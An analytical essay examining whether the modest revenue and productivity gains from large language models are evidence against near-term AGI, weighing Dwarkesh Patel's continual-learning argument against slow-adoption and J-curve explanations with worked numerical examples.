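# Does the limited economic value of large language models count against near-term AGI?

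## What the dispute is about and how value is measured

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in text, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people do. LLMs now pass many tests that once looked like good markers of human-level intelligence, yet they have generated far less revenue and changed far fewer workplaces than one would expect of an AGI. AI researchers, economists and forecasters disagree over whether that shortfall is evidence that AGI is still a long way off.

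GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that tests how efficiently a system picks up new skills. It achieved that score with proprietary supporting software and scored 62.7% with the test's neutral software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published results showing that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relaying The Information. Yet when Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, 89% reported no effect of AI on labour productivity over the previous three years.

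Timing explains some of this contrast. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, more than seven months before Astra came out. But the research firm Gartner asked 2,002 technology executives a similar question between May and July 2026, and only 13% said AI had added significant value, according to NDTV's *Just 13% Of Companies Getting Real Return On Investment From AI* (2026). "Significant value" is a vaguer measure than productivity, so the two surveys don't establish a trend, but they do suggest that another half-year of better models had not resolved the puzzle.

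### What the tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Many of the newest benchmarks test agents, which are LLMs run inside a software loop. The model outputs an instruction, such as a web search or a few lines of code. The software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to select its next step. The surrounding software substantially affects scores, which is why Astra has two very different scores on the same puzzles.

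Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to express results in human terms. They timed people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In the usual logistic form, a model with horizon *h* completes a task that takes a person time *t* with probability 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. The horizon measures human working time, not how long the model runs.

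An employer may need a model to succeed much more often than half the time. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours in April 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Results also depend on the kind of task. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones for METR's November update. One of these tasks was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue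 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On software benchmarks alone, Fable leads Astra by 167 to 164. An ECI point doesn't correspond to a fixed number of hours or dollars, so the index works well for comparing models with one another but poorly for comparing them with an employee.

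### Economic definitions of AGI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people may one day date the creation of AGI to around then, and perhaps to Astra itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said that a near-perfect score on that benchmark does not prove AGI. Whether either claim conflicts with the economic evidence depends on how AGI is defined, and several of the best-known definitions are economic.

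OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "generally smarter than humans", a description that does not mention work.

A contract needs a firmer definition than either. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technologies, and its commercial rights were to lapse once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the terms changed. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under an agreement from the year before, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the two companies announced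 that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments to it would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

Other definitions are based on jobs. The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument set off much of the present debate, defines AGI as the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs (Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*). The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

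These choices affect what economic data can prove. If the Microsoft contract had depended on profits already earned, OpenAI's accounts would have settled whether it had reached AGI, and a popular product of ordinary intelligence might have qualified. Patel's definition concerns what a system could do, so low revenue is evidence against AGI only if employers would quickly buy a system that could do the work. The Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit is loose enough to admit a system that cost four times as much as the professional it outperformed. Few employers would buy such a system for routine work, so AGI in this sense could exist for a while with little revenue. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, is stricter and requires that most purely cognitive labour be automatable at better quality, speed and cost than humans offer. If such a system were on sale, very low sales would need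 an explanation.

Revenue is least useful for judging whether AI meets a definition that doesn't mention price or sale. A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, quotes the group's definition as requiring AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A laboratory could keep such a system to itself and earn nothing from it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* examines a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus that a model could satisfy while still being unable to do most remote jobs.

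### Four measures of value

"Economic value" is just as slippery, and the dispute mixes at least four measures of it.

Revenue is what customers pay AI companies. News reports often give it as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. A company that takes in $2 billion in December has a run rate of $24 billion, even if it took in only $12 billion over the year. Revenue leaves out a company's own use of its models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, and no customer paid for that use.

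Firm productivity is output per worker or per hour. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, which rises only when a firm sells more or employs fewer people, so it can lag real changes in the work. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found a productivity paradox. They think delayed revenue is the likely reason.

Economists studying a whole country's output often look at total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. ITPro reports one estimate that puts AI's contribution at 1.5 percentage points over a decade. Spread evenly, that is 0.15 points a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has set a much higher standard. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry's claims about AGI, quotes him as saying that the real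 benchmark is "the world growing at 10 percent".

The last measure is the benefit to users, or what a tool is worth to them regardless of what they pay. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The trades are hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that makes the tools, but the questions are meant to measure a benefit that revenue doesn't capture.

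The measures can give very different results, as a hypothetical example shows. A firm has 100 salaried employees who earn $50 an hour and work 40 hours a week. A chatbot saves each of them one hour a week.

| What happens | AI company's revenue | Firm's sales per employee | National output | Benefit to the employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is free and they go home early | None | No change | No change | 100 free hours a week, worth $5,000 at their wage |
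| The tool is free and they use the hour to serve new customers | None | Up by as much as 2.6% | Up | Little, unless pay rises |
| The tool is free and they use the hour to win customers from a rival | None | Up by as much as 2.6% | No change | Little, unless pay rises |
| The firm pays $20 a month for each of them and they go home early | $24,000 a year | No change | No change | 100 free hours a week, worth $5,000 at their wage |

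In the last case, the employees' free time is worth about $250,000 over a 50-week year, roughly ten times what the AI company receives, yet an executive could truthfully report no effect on productivity. *80% of employees feel more productive from AI* (Loran, 2026) compares that 80% with the 37% of companies that see AI in their profits. Those figures are consistent with employees taking their gains as free time, but also with employees overrating their gains.

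### The argument in dispute

Patel's argument uses revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year between them, so he reasons that buyers would spend trillions a year on systems that could really replace them, and AI companies take in nothing like that. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. AGI-level systems would do work worth trillions of dollars a year to employers.
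2. Employers would start paying for that work soon after such systems went on sale.
3. Present systems earn far less.
4. So present systems are not at AGI level.
5. A shortfall this large takes a long time to close, so AGI is not near.

The fourth line follows from the first three, but the fifth needs separate support because a large gap in revenue doesn't necessarily mean a long wait. If revenue tripled every year, it would close a hundredfold gap in a little over four years. Patel himself expects AGI in the next decade or two.

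Low revenue can also be evidence against near-term AGI without being proof. How strong the evidence is depends on how much more likely low revenue would be if AGI were far off than if it were near. Suppose someone thinks the two equally likely, and expects low revenue with a probability of 90% if AGI is far off and 30% if it is near. Seeing low revenue should cut their probability of near-term AGI from 50% to 25%. If they instead expect low revenue with a probability of 80% if AGI is near, their probability of near-term AGI should fall only to about 47%. These numbers are invented, but much of the dispute is over which pair is closer to the truth.

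People hold four views of the argument, and all agree that present systems earn far less than trillions of dollars. Patel and others accept every step of the argument and think the models lack abilities that most jobs require.

A second group blames slow adoption for the missing revenue and expects adoption to catch up within a few years. It rejects the claim that revenue soon follows once models can do useful work. Executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that businesses are spending billions on AI tools and that most have not worked out what to do next. If that is right, some of the missing revenue reflects ability that firms have bought but not yet used.

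Some people expect adoption to stay slow no matter how capable the models become. They reject the same claim, for reasons that would still hold if the models improved. They would also doubt that AGI-level systems could soon be worth trillions a year to employers. They see low revenue as weak evidence about what the models can do, but as good evidence that economic upheaval is some way off.

The remaining view is that AGI could arrive before its effects show in the wider economy. People who hold this view can accept the first four lines and reject the fifth. An AI company might use its models to automate the work of building better ones, and reach AGI while its sales were still modest. METR examined this possibility at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and AI use in research could account for about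 80% of that acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

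## The case that the models lack abilities most jobs need

Patel formed his view partly by trying to use LLMs in his own work. By June 2025 he had spent more than a hundred hours on small tools for his podcast, meant to tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post online and help him draft essays. These are short, self-contained tasks with text as both input and output, so they should suit a language model as well as any work does. He rated the models five out of ten and kept paying a person to do the transcripts. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) concludes that big companies haven't rebuilt their workflows around LLMs because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because their management is stodgy.

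### Learning on the job

He thinks the ability that matters most is continual learning, or lasting improvement from experience on the job. A new video editor may do mediocre work in her first week. After six months she has learned, without a specially designed course, what her employer likes, what the audience responds to and which mistakes she tends to make.

By contrast, an LLM's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, change during training but normally stay fixed after release, however much people use it. The model can still adapt within a session, because its input (its context) includes everything written so far. When Patel replaced a bad paragraph with his own version, the model's next suggestions got better, but the improvement was lost when the session ended.

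Users can carry some lessons from one session to the next by writing better instructions. Patel compares this to saxophone lessons in which the teacher dismisses each student at the first mistake and gives the next one written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn the saxophone that way, because much of the skill can't be put into words. He had a milder version of this problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which condenses long sessions into summaries. It often undid improvements he and the model had worked out together, because the summary omitted the reasons for them.

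So the models can do many of the tasks in a job but not the whole job. Patel guessed that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He was answering Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who had said white-collar work should be automatable within five years even if progress stalled, because data on each task was easy enough to collect and the rewards were so large.

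### Training skills one at a time

In a December 2025 essay, Patel explains why he doubts that plan. At a dinner, a biologist told an AI researcher that part of her work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel thinks this missed the point, because her laboratory prepares slides in its own way and a job contains hundreds of small tasks that are just as specific to the workplace. In his view, people are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each of these tasks.

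The disagreement depends on how much a custom classifier costs to build. If, hypothetically, the slide check takes the biologist 20 hours a year and her time costs $50 an hour, a $20,000 classifier is a waste of money, but a $500 one would pay for itself in six months. Coding agents lower that cost. An agent that noticed the need, asked the biologist to label some slides and trained the classifier itself would do much of what Patel says the models can't do. He considered something like this in June 2025 and thought it sounded "really hard". It looks less hard now that the best models can finish some tasks that take a person a working week, although building a classifier on request is easier than realising that the laboratory needs one.

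Patel also points out that AI companies pay suppliers for environments in which a model practises tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel, while software checks the results. Training then reinforces behaviour that led to correct results, a method called reinforcement learning. Patel argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. He sees the same pattern in robotics. With very little practice, people can do useful work by controlling existing robots remotely, so the hardware is good enough. Yet companies have to gather data in a thousand homes to teach a robot to fold laundry.

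The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a company might train models in particular skills even if it expected a humanlike learner soon. It may be cheaper to teach a common skill once, before release, than to have every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other standard tools but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. A company that expected to have a humanlike learner in three years would also want something to sell in the meantime, and its competitors would be selling models that were good at Excel. The spending is therefore stronger evidence that AI companies don't expect such a learner within months than that they think it is ten years away.

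In a passage that Patel quotes, the AI researcher Beren Millidge describes current training as a large-scale repeat of the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. Programmers built those systems by interviewing specialists and writing their knowledge down as explicit rules. Adding each rule by hand made the systems laborious to build and maintain. Companies now pay doctors and other experts to write out examples of their reasoning, then train models to imitate those examples. Millidge takes the need for so much expert effort as a sign that the models lack the "critical core of learning" that AGI must have, and says it made him expect AGI slightly later.

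"Slightly" seems right. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for a large part of what people credit to better algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which reports an experiment on Patel's site, supports this. It compares model designs from GPT-2 (2019) to the more recent OLMo-2, and training data from a small 2019 collection of web pages to a much larger and better-filtered one from 2025. On a naive reading, which the article later qualifies, most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from the data. But that data was general web text rather than lessons in particular jobs, so the result doesn't show that models acquire skills one by one. LLMs also often cope with tasks that nobody wrote an example for, whereas expert systems had no way to handle a case their rules didn't cover.

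### Skilled immigrants and slow employers

The models may earn limited revenue because they lack abilities most jobs need, or because employers have been slow to adopt systems that are already good enough. Patel calls the slow-adoption explanation "cope", slang for a comforting excuse, though he agrees that the models already provide a lot of value in coding.

Patel's best argument here comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes answers the claim that new technologies take a long time to integrate into the economy by pointing out that highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants integrate immediately. He says AGI will be able to do whatever lets them do so. Patel adds that an AI worker should be easier to take on than a person, because it could read a company's files and messages in minutes, and an employer who had vetted one copy could start another without the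 risk of a bad hire. He therefore takes the gap between AI revenue and knowledge workers' wages, which he put at four orders of magnitude, as a measure of how much ability the models lack.

How far the comparison applies depends on what counts as AGI. Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, uses the term for a system that can autonomously do the kinds of things ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies, and he notes that no such system exists yet. Such a system wouldn't have to wait for a cautious employer to adopt it, because it could help set up a competitor. This is a strong reply to someone who thinks true AGI would sit unused for decades.

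It is a much weaker explanation of low revenue today. A model that can do two-thirds of an accountant's tasks can't fill an accountant's vacancy the way a skilled immigrant could. The firm has to divide the work differently and decide who checks the output, which takes time. The missing abilities then cause the slow adoption, so it would be odd to call either one an excuse for the other. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz includes a response to the June essay from a commenter named Rohit, who asks whether large economic effects need humanlike labour at all. Firms might get them by reorganising work around what models can already do.

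Byrnes has also picked the immigrants who do best. Others take jobs well below their abilities because they lack a local licence or because employers distrust foreign experience, and an AI system could face both problems. A thousand copies of a vetted worker may also all make the same mistake, so an employer might reasonably test the first one for longer than it would test a person.

### Reliability and generalisation

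Besides continual learning, the models may also lack reliability. In 2023 Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, what the most likely reason would be if LLMs turned out to have disappointing economic value. Sutskever said he didn't expect them to disappoint, but that if they did, the reason would be reliability. If people still have to check every answer, the models are worth much less.

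Errors compound over a long job. If a job has 20 steps and a system has a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it completes the whole job correctly only 36% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% about 98%. Real agents can notice and fix some of their own mistakes, so these figures understate their success rates, but they show why a small improvement in reliability can make a large difference to an employer. They also suggest that revenue could rise quickly without continual learning.

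A related weakness is poor sample efficiency, meaning that models need far more examples than people do to learn something new. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* contrasts a teenager, who learns to drive in under 100 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which had logged millions of hours and were still working up to motorways and snow. The comparison leaves out the roughly 90,000 waking hours the teenager has already spent learning how objects and people move, but the difference is still large. Poor sample efficiency matters most where examples are scarce, such as when one employer wants something done in an unusual way.

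Patel has another explanation for why models have produced less economic value than their test scores would suggest. In knowledge work, the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value, and one weak contributor can spoil everyone else's work. A model that matches the median professional may therefore be worth much less than the comparison suggests. By the same reasoning, its value could jump once it matches the best.

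### Substitutes for learning on the job

Many of Patel's critics agree that continual learning is unsolved but think firms can get most of the benefit in other ways. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, points out that a few paragraphs of Patel's own writing were enough to improve the model's suggestions. Patel could collect good examples and supply them at the start of every session. To avoid losing improvements in his code, the model could leave a comment explaining why each one was there, as a programmer would. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz reprints, thinks that light retraining on Patel's examples would probably solve his podcast problems, but that nobody had yet built an easy-to-use feature for this. If so, Patel's problems are due more to a gap in the products on sale than to a limit of the technology.

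Mowshowitz adds that people are expensive to train too. A doctor in the United States needs a college degree, four years of medical school and then years of subsidised residency. Mowshowitz also cites an estimate from Claude Opus that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, and that a little less than half of that learning happens on the job. An estimate from a language model deserves little weight, but if it is roughly right, more than half of human learning happens away from the job, as a model's training does.

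Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, observes that much of what makes a firm work is unwritten, which is a problem for new staff as well as for AI. That is a good reason not to judge a model by its first week. But it doesn't answer Patel, because new staff learn what is unwritten by watching colleagues, asking questions and making mistakes. A firm can help a model by recording more of what it does, but someone has to realise what is worth recording.

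Pooling experience is a more ambitious substitute. A reader's comment under Patel's December essay concedes that a model might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a skill. But a company with tens of thousands of copies at work could collect that experience, build practice environments from it and retrain the model. In 18 days, 10,000 copies would gather enough experience to match six months of one person's practice, not counting the time for retraining. Millidge has suggested to Patel that specialised agents might do this routinely and return what they learn to a shared model. Each agent would combine job-specific knowledge with what Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls a "cognitive core", the part of a model that does general reasoning.

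Pooling what copies of a model learn works for skills that many employers want, such as preparing a tax return. It helps Patel's video editor much less, because the 10,000 copies work for different clients, and what one copy learns about another client's taste may be useless to Patel or confidential. Notes and a long context work better there, at least for preferences that somebody can put into words. Neither approach covers tacit knowledge specific to one workplace, and nobody has a good estimate of how much of the average job consists of it. Mowshowitz suspects that Patel, who does unusual work very well, overestimates the share. Greenblatt thinks that something other than learning on the job limits the models at most useful tasks. In mid-2025 the models couldn't match a person given three hours on a software problem, and he thought they were usually just confused or bad at acting as agents.

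Greenblatt also doubts that human learning is different in kind from how models learn. He suggests that people mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. The models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but both weaknesses are matters of degree and were shrinking. He agrees with Patel on the main economic point and doesn't expect mass automation of white-collar work without further progress in AI.

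### What continual learning looked like by late 2026

The heads of AI companies disagreed about how hard the problem was. Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel in late 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence to the contrary. His claim is hard to weigh because the evidence is unpublished and his company sells the product.

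Google's Titans and HOPE are network designs in which part of the network keeps changing during use, which is close to what Patel wants. Neither had reached the scale of the leading models by the end of 2025, so it was unclear whether they would help with real jobs.

In 2026, GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, which means that it learned unfamiliar rules while working on a task. It scored much lower with neutral software, which suggests that the software around a model can make up for much of what the model doesn't retain by itself. This supports the case for long contexts and memory files. But the puzzles give quick, clear feedback, while an editor may wait weeks to find out whether an audience liked her work. ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test whether a system gets better at its job over several months.

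A direct test of on-the-job learning would give a model to a firm for six months, then compare it with a fresh copy of the same model on new work from that firm. The fresh copy would have the same files but none of the notes or retraining from those six months. If the experienced copy improved about as much as a new employee would over the same period, it wouldn't matter to the employer whether the improvement was in the model's weights or in its notes. There is much less public evidence of this kind than evidence from benchmarks, and a product that a company labels "continual learning" wouldn't supply it.

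### When moving the goalposts is reasonable

Patel admits that sceptics keep changing what they demand of AI. In 2020, he would have been certain that a model like Gemini 3, Google's leading model in late 2025, could automate half of knowledge work. Researchers have since built models that have general understanding, learn from a few examples and reason, and he once thought each of these abilities might be enough. He concludes that intelligence and work involve more than he had realised, citing as evidence that the models have not earned trillions in revenue.

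Part of this is ordinary learning from a failed prediction. Patel can keep his definition of AGI, which is about automating jobs, and still change his mind about which abilities it requires.

Low revenue alone doesn't prove that some further ability is missing. Suppose that an AI company solves continual learning and revenue stays low. Beforehand, someone gives a 40% chance that continual learning was the last missing ability, 30% that another is missing and 30% that employers are slow. They think low revenue has a probability of 20% in the first case and 80% in each of the others. After seeing it, they should lower the first possibility to about 14% and raise the other two to about 43% each. The low revenue counts against Patel's present diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether another ability is missing or employers are slow. To choose between those explanations, he would need other evidence,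 such as whether the model can do a whole job when an employer makes every effort to use it.

Patel admits that he expects to be in roughly this position in 2030, saying that AI also needs "X, Y, and Z". But a missing ability he hasn't named could explain any shortfall. His view is testable to the extent that he names the ability in advance and says what should happen once models have it. He has done this for continual learning.

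### What Patel has committed to

Across the two essays Patel makes several predictions that later events can check.

| Prediction | Date | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week | Even odds by 2028 | June 2025 |
| AI learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person, for any white-collar work | Even odds by 2032 | June 2025 |
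| AI companies release something they call continual learning, which is real but partial progress | Probably 2026 | December 2025 |
| Continual learning reaches human level | May take another 5 to 10 years | December 2025 |
| AI companies earn hundreds of billions of dollars and have made significant progress on continual learning, but have not automated all knowledge work | By 2030 | December 2025 |
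| The first company to make headway on continual learning does not leave its rivals far behind | No date | December 2025 |

The table omits Patel's guess that less than 25% of white-collar employment would go, because it assumed that AI progress would stop in June 2025, which didn't happen. A single outcome can hardly refute an even-odds forecast, although an AI system that handled the taxes well before 2028 would suggest that he had been too cautious. Mowshowitz would bet on earlier dates for both the taxes and continual learning. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, broadly agreed with Patel's date for the taxes but gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up AI research. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could discover how to achieve continual learning.

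Patel thinks the wait for AGI could be long if it doesn't arrive by about 2030. The computing power used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold every five years, and he doesn't think chips, electricity or money can sustain that beyond this decade. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and the chance of AGI in any given year would fall.

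The revenue prediction for 2030 does little to distinguish Patel's view from his critics', because someone who blames slow adoption could also expect hundreds of billions in revenue and many knowledge workers still in their jobs. His June 2025 claim that solving continual learning would bring "a huge discontinuity" in the models' value provides a better test. If models learn on the job as people do and employers buy them in large numbers within a year or two, he will have been right about what was holding revenue back. If such models are on sale for several years and most firms still get little from them, the slow-adoption explanation will be much harder to dismiss as cope.

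## The case that adoption is lagging and will soon catch up

In early 2026 Patel repeated his "cope" charge to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who rejected it. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*, Amodei says that the models' capabilities are improving fast and that their spread through the economy lags behind but is also "extremely fast, but not instant".

Amodei doesn't think that present models are AGI. He expects a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, which his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes as matching Nobel Prize winners and able to use the same software as a person at a desk. He says everyone in Washington would know if it existed. But he thinks existing methods are enough to earn trillions of dollars without humanlike learning on the job, and that the money will arrive some time after the ability. He guesses the delay will be a year or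 two, but says it could be as long as five.

Anthropic's spending is consistent with this. Data centres take a year or two to build, and Amodei says that if he bought $1 trillion a year of computing power for the end of 2027 and revenue came to only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. Patel thought this caution seemed inconsistent with a forecast that genius-level AI is imminent. A chief executive who was confident in the models but unsure of customer demand would be this cautious, but so would one who privately doubted the models.

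### The capability overhang

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. This gap is hard to measure, so OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares heavy users of ChatGPT with typical ones instead.

Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text a model generates while working towards an answer. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. OpenAI's employees averaged fifteen times as many as the typical subscriber. Among monthly users of the business version, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning.

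These figures show that customers use the same product very differently, but not that light users would gain much by using it more. Someone with few hard problems has little use for more reasoning, and spreadsheets probably have a similar gap between heavy and typical users. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used advanced features reported saving more time, but people whose work suits the tool would both use those features and save more time.

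The better evidence that adoption is lagging is GDPval, OpenAI's test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Recent models completed about 70% of the tasks to the standard of industry experts, and most firms use these models for far less. However, success on such tasks may not carry over to a real job.

By the start of 2026, Microsoft's Nadella and OpenAI's Fidji Simo were both presenting users as the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*. Both companies sell AI, and heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that OpenAI's warning is also advertising. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspects that talk of a capability gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't yet meet a clear need. He argues that if people can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT on an average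 day, it hasn't changed their lives.

### What holds a firm up

The case is stronger for individual firms, where the obstacles to adoption are easy to identify. For example, an insurer might want an AI agent to settle simple claims.

The first delay is procurement. Amodei describes executives who must be convinced that a tool is worth $50 million, then explain it to managers two levels below them and plan how to roll it out to 3,000 developers. The legal department must also approve it. A good enough product shortens this process, and he says some companies skip some of their usual purchasing steps to get Claude Code.

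Security review raises a newer problem, because the insurer designed its controls for people. The independent writer daveshap points out in *Dwarkesh Patel is WRONG about the "Output Gap"* that an agent with the wrong permissions could read every email on the company's server. He thinks most organisations have no good way to give a software agent its own identity and limited access.

Even with permission, the agent needs data that may be spread across several old systems, with the policy in one database, the claim in another and the customer's letters in a scanned archive. Somebody has to connect these systems. Amodei says the model can often do such work itself, but a person still has to notice that it is needed and ask the model to do it.

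The insurer also has to redesign the work. Daveshap's main complaint is that Patel is waiting for a "drop-in" worker, when a job is only a bundle of tasks put together to suit one person. The agent might settle small claims and pass disputed ones to staff, who would then handle only difficult cases. That would affect how many people the insurer needs, what it pays them and how it judges their work.

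The insurer still has to settle liability and train its staff. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim, the insurer needs to know who is responsible and whether the AI company will share the loss. Staff have to learn which cases to delegate and how to spot mistakes that look plausible, and they work more slowly while they learn.

Procurement and security review mostly need to be done only once. Once the insurer has approved an agent for claims, its underwriters can start with much of the paperwork done, which is a good reason to expect adoption to speed up. But each kind of work needs its own redesign.

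Some firms may also be right to wait. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks it makes sense for most companies not to invest heavily in adapting today's models to their work while models are improving so quickly. Suppose a project costs $1 million now and saves $600,000 a year, but better models will cut its cost to $300,000 in a year. The project would pay for itself in 20 months if started now, yet the firm comes out $100,000 ahead by waiting, because the $700,000 reduction in cost exceeds the $600,000 in lost savings. In such cases low adoption results from fast progress, which is nearly the opposite of what Patel infers from it.

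### The productivity J-curve

Firms that adopt a new technology without waiting may look less productive at first and more productive later. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains why this happens with general purpose technologies, such as steam power and computers, which affect most industries and need other changes before they pay off. Many of those changes produce assets that don't appear on balance sheets, such as trained staff and better procedures. Accountants record the cost of these assets immediately, but the benefit appears later, as extra output that the recorded assets don't explain.

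A hypothetical firm with 100 workers takes ten of them off their normal jobs for two years to rebuild its processes around AI.

| | Before | During each of the two years | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers serving customers | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Measured output a year | $10m | $9m | $11.5m |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $115,000 |
| Hidden assets built a year | None | $1m | None |

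Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 28%, but both figures are misleading. The firm's true output didn't fall during the rebuilding, because the ten workers were making something worth $1 million a year. Afterwards, $200,000 of the additional $1.5 million in output is a 10% annual return on $2 million of hidden assets.

For a whole economy with one type of new capital, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors write the amount by which official statistics understate TFP growth as

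(λ/*z* − 1) × (*zI*/*Y*) × (*g_I* − *g_K*)

Here λ/*z* is the value created by each dollar of measured investment, including hidden assets and the cost of adjustment. *zI*/*Y* is measured investment as a share of output, *g_I* is the growth rate of that investment, and *g_K* is the growth rate of the capital stock. If every dollar of AI spending comes with two dollars of hidden investment, AI spending is 2% of output, and investment grows at 30% a year while capital grows at 10%, the statistics understate growth by 0.8 percentage points. The error disappears when investment growth slows to the growth rate of capital. If investment growth slows further, the statistics overstate growth.

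The J-curve is limited as evidence because a failed investment begins the same way. If the firm's output had gone back to $10 million after the rebuilding, its first two years would have looked identical. The economists estimate hidden assets from stock prices, assuming that investors value companies correctly, so they would count a bubble as hidden capital.

The J-curve also explains weak productivity better than it explains the low revenue in Patel's argument. Firms in the investment phase should already be buying AI, even if it has done little for their productivity so far. The J-curve explains low revenue only to the extent that firms must reorganise before they can use much AI.

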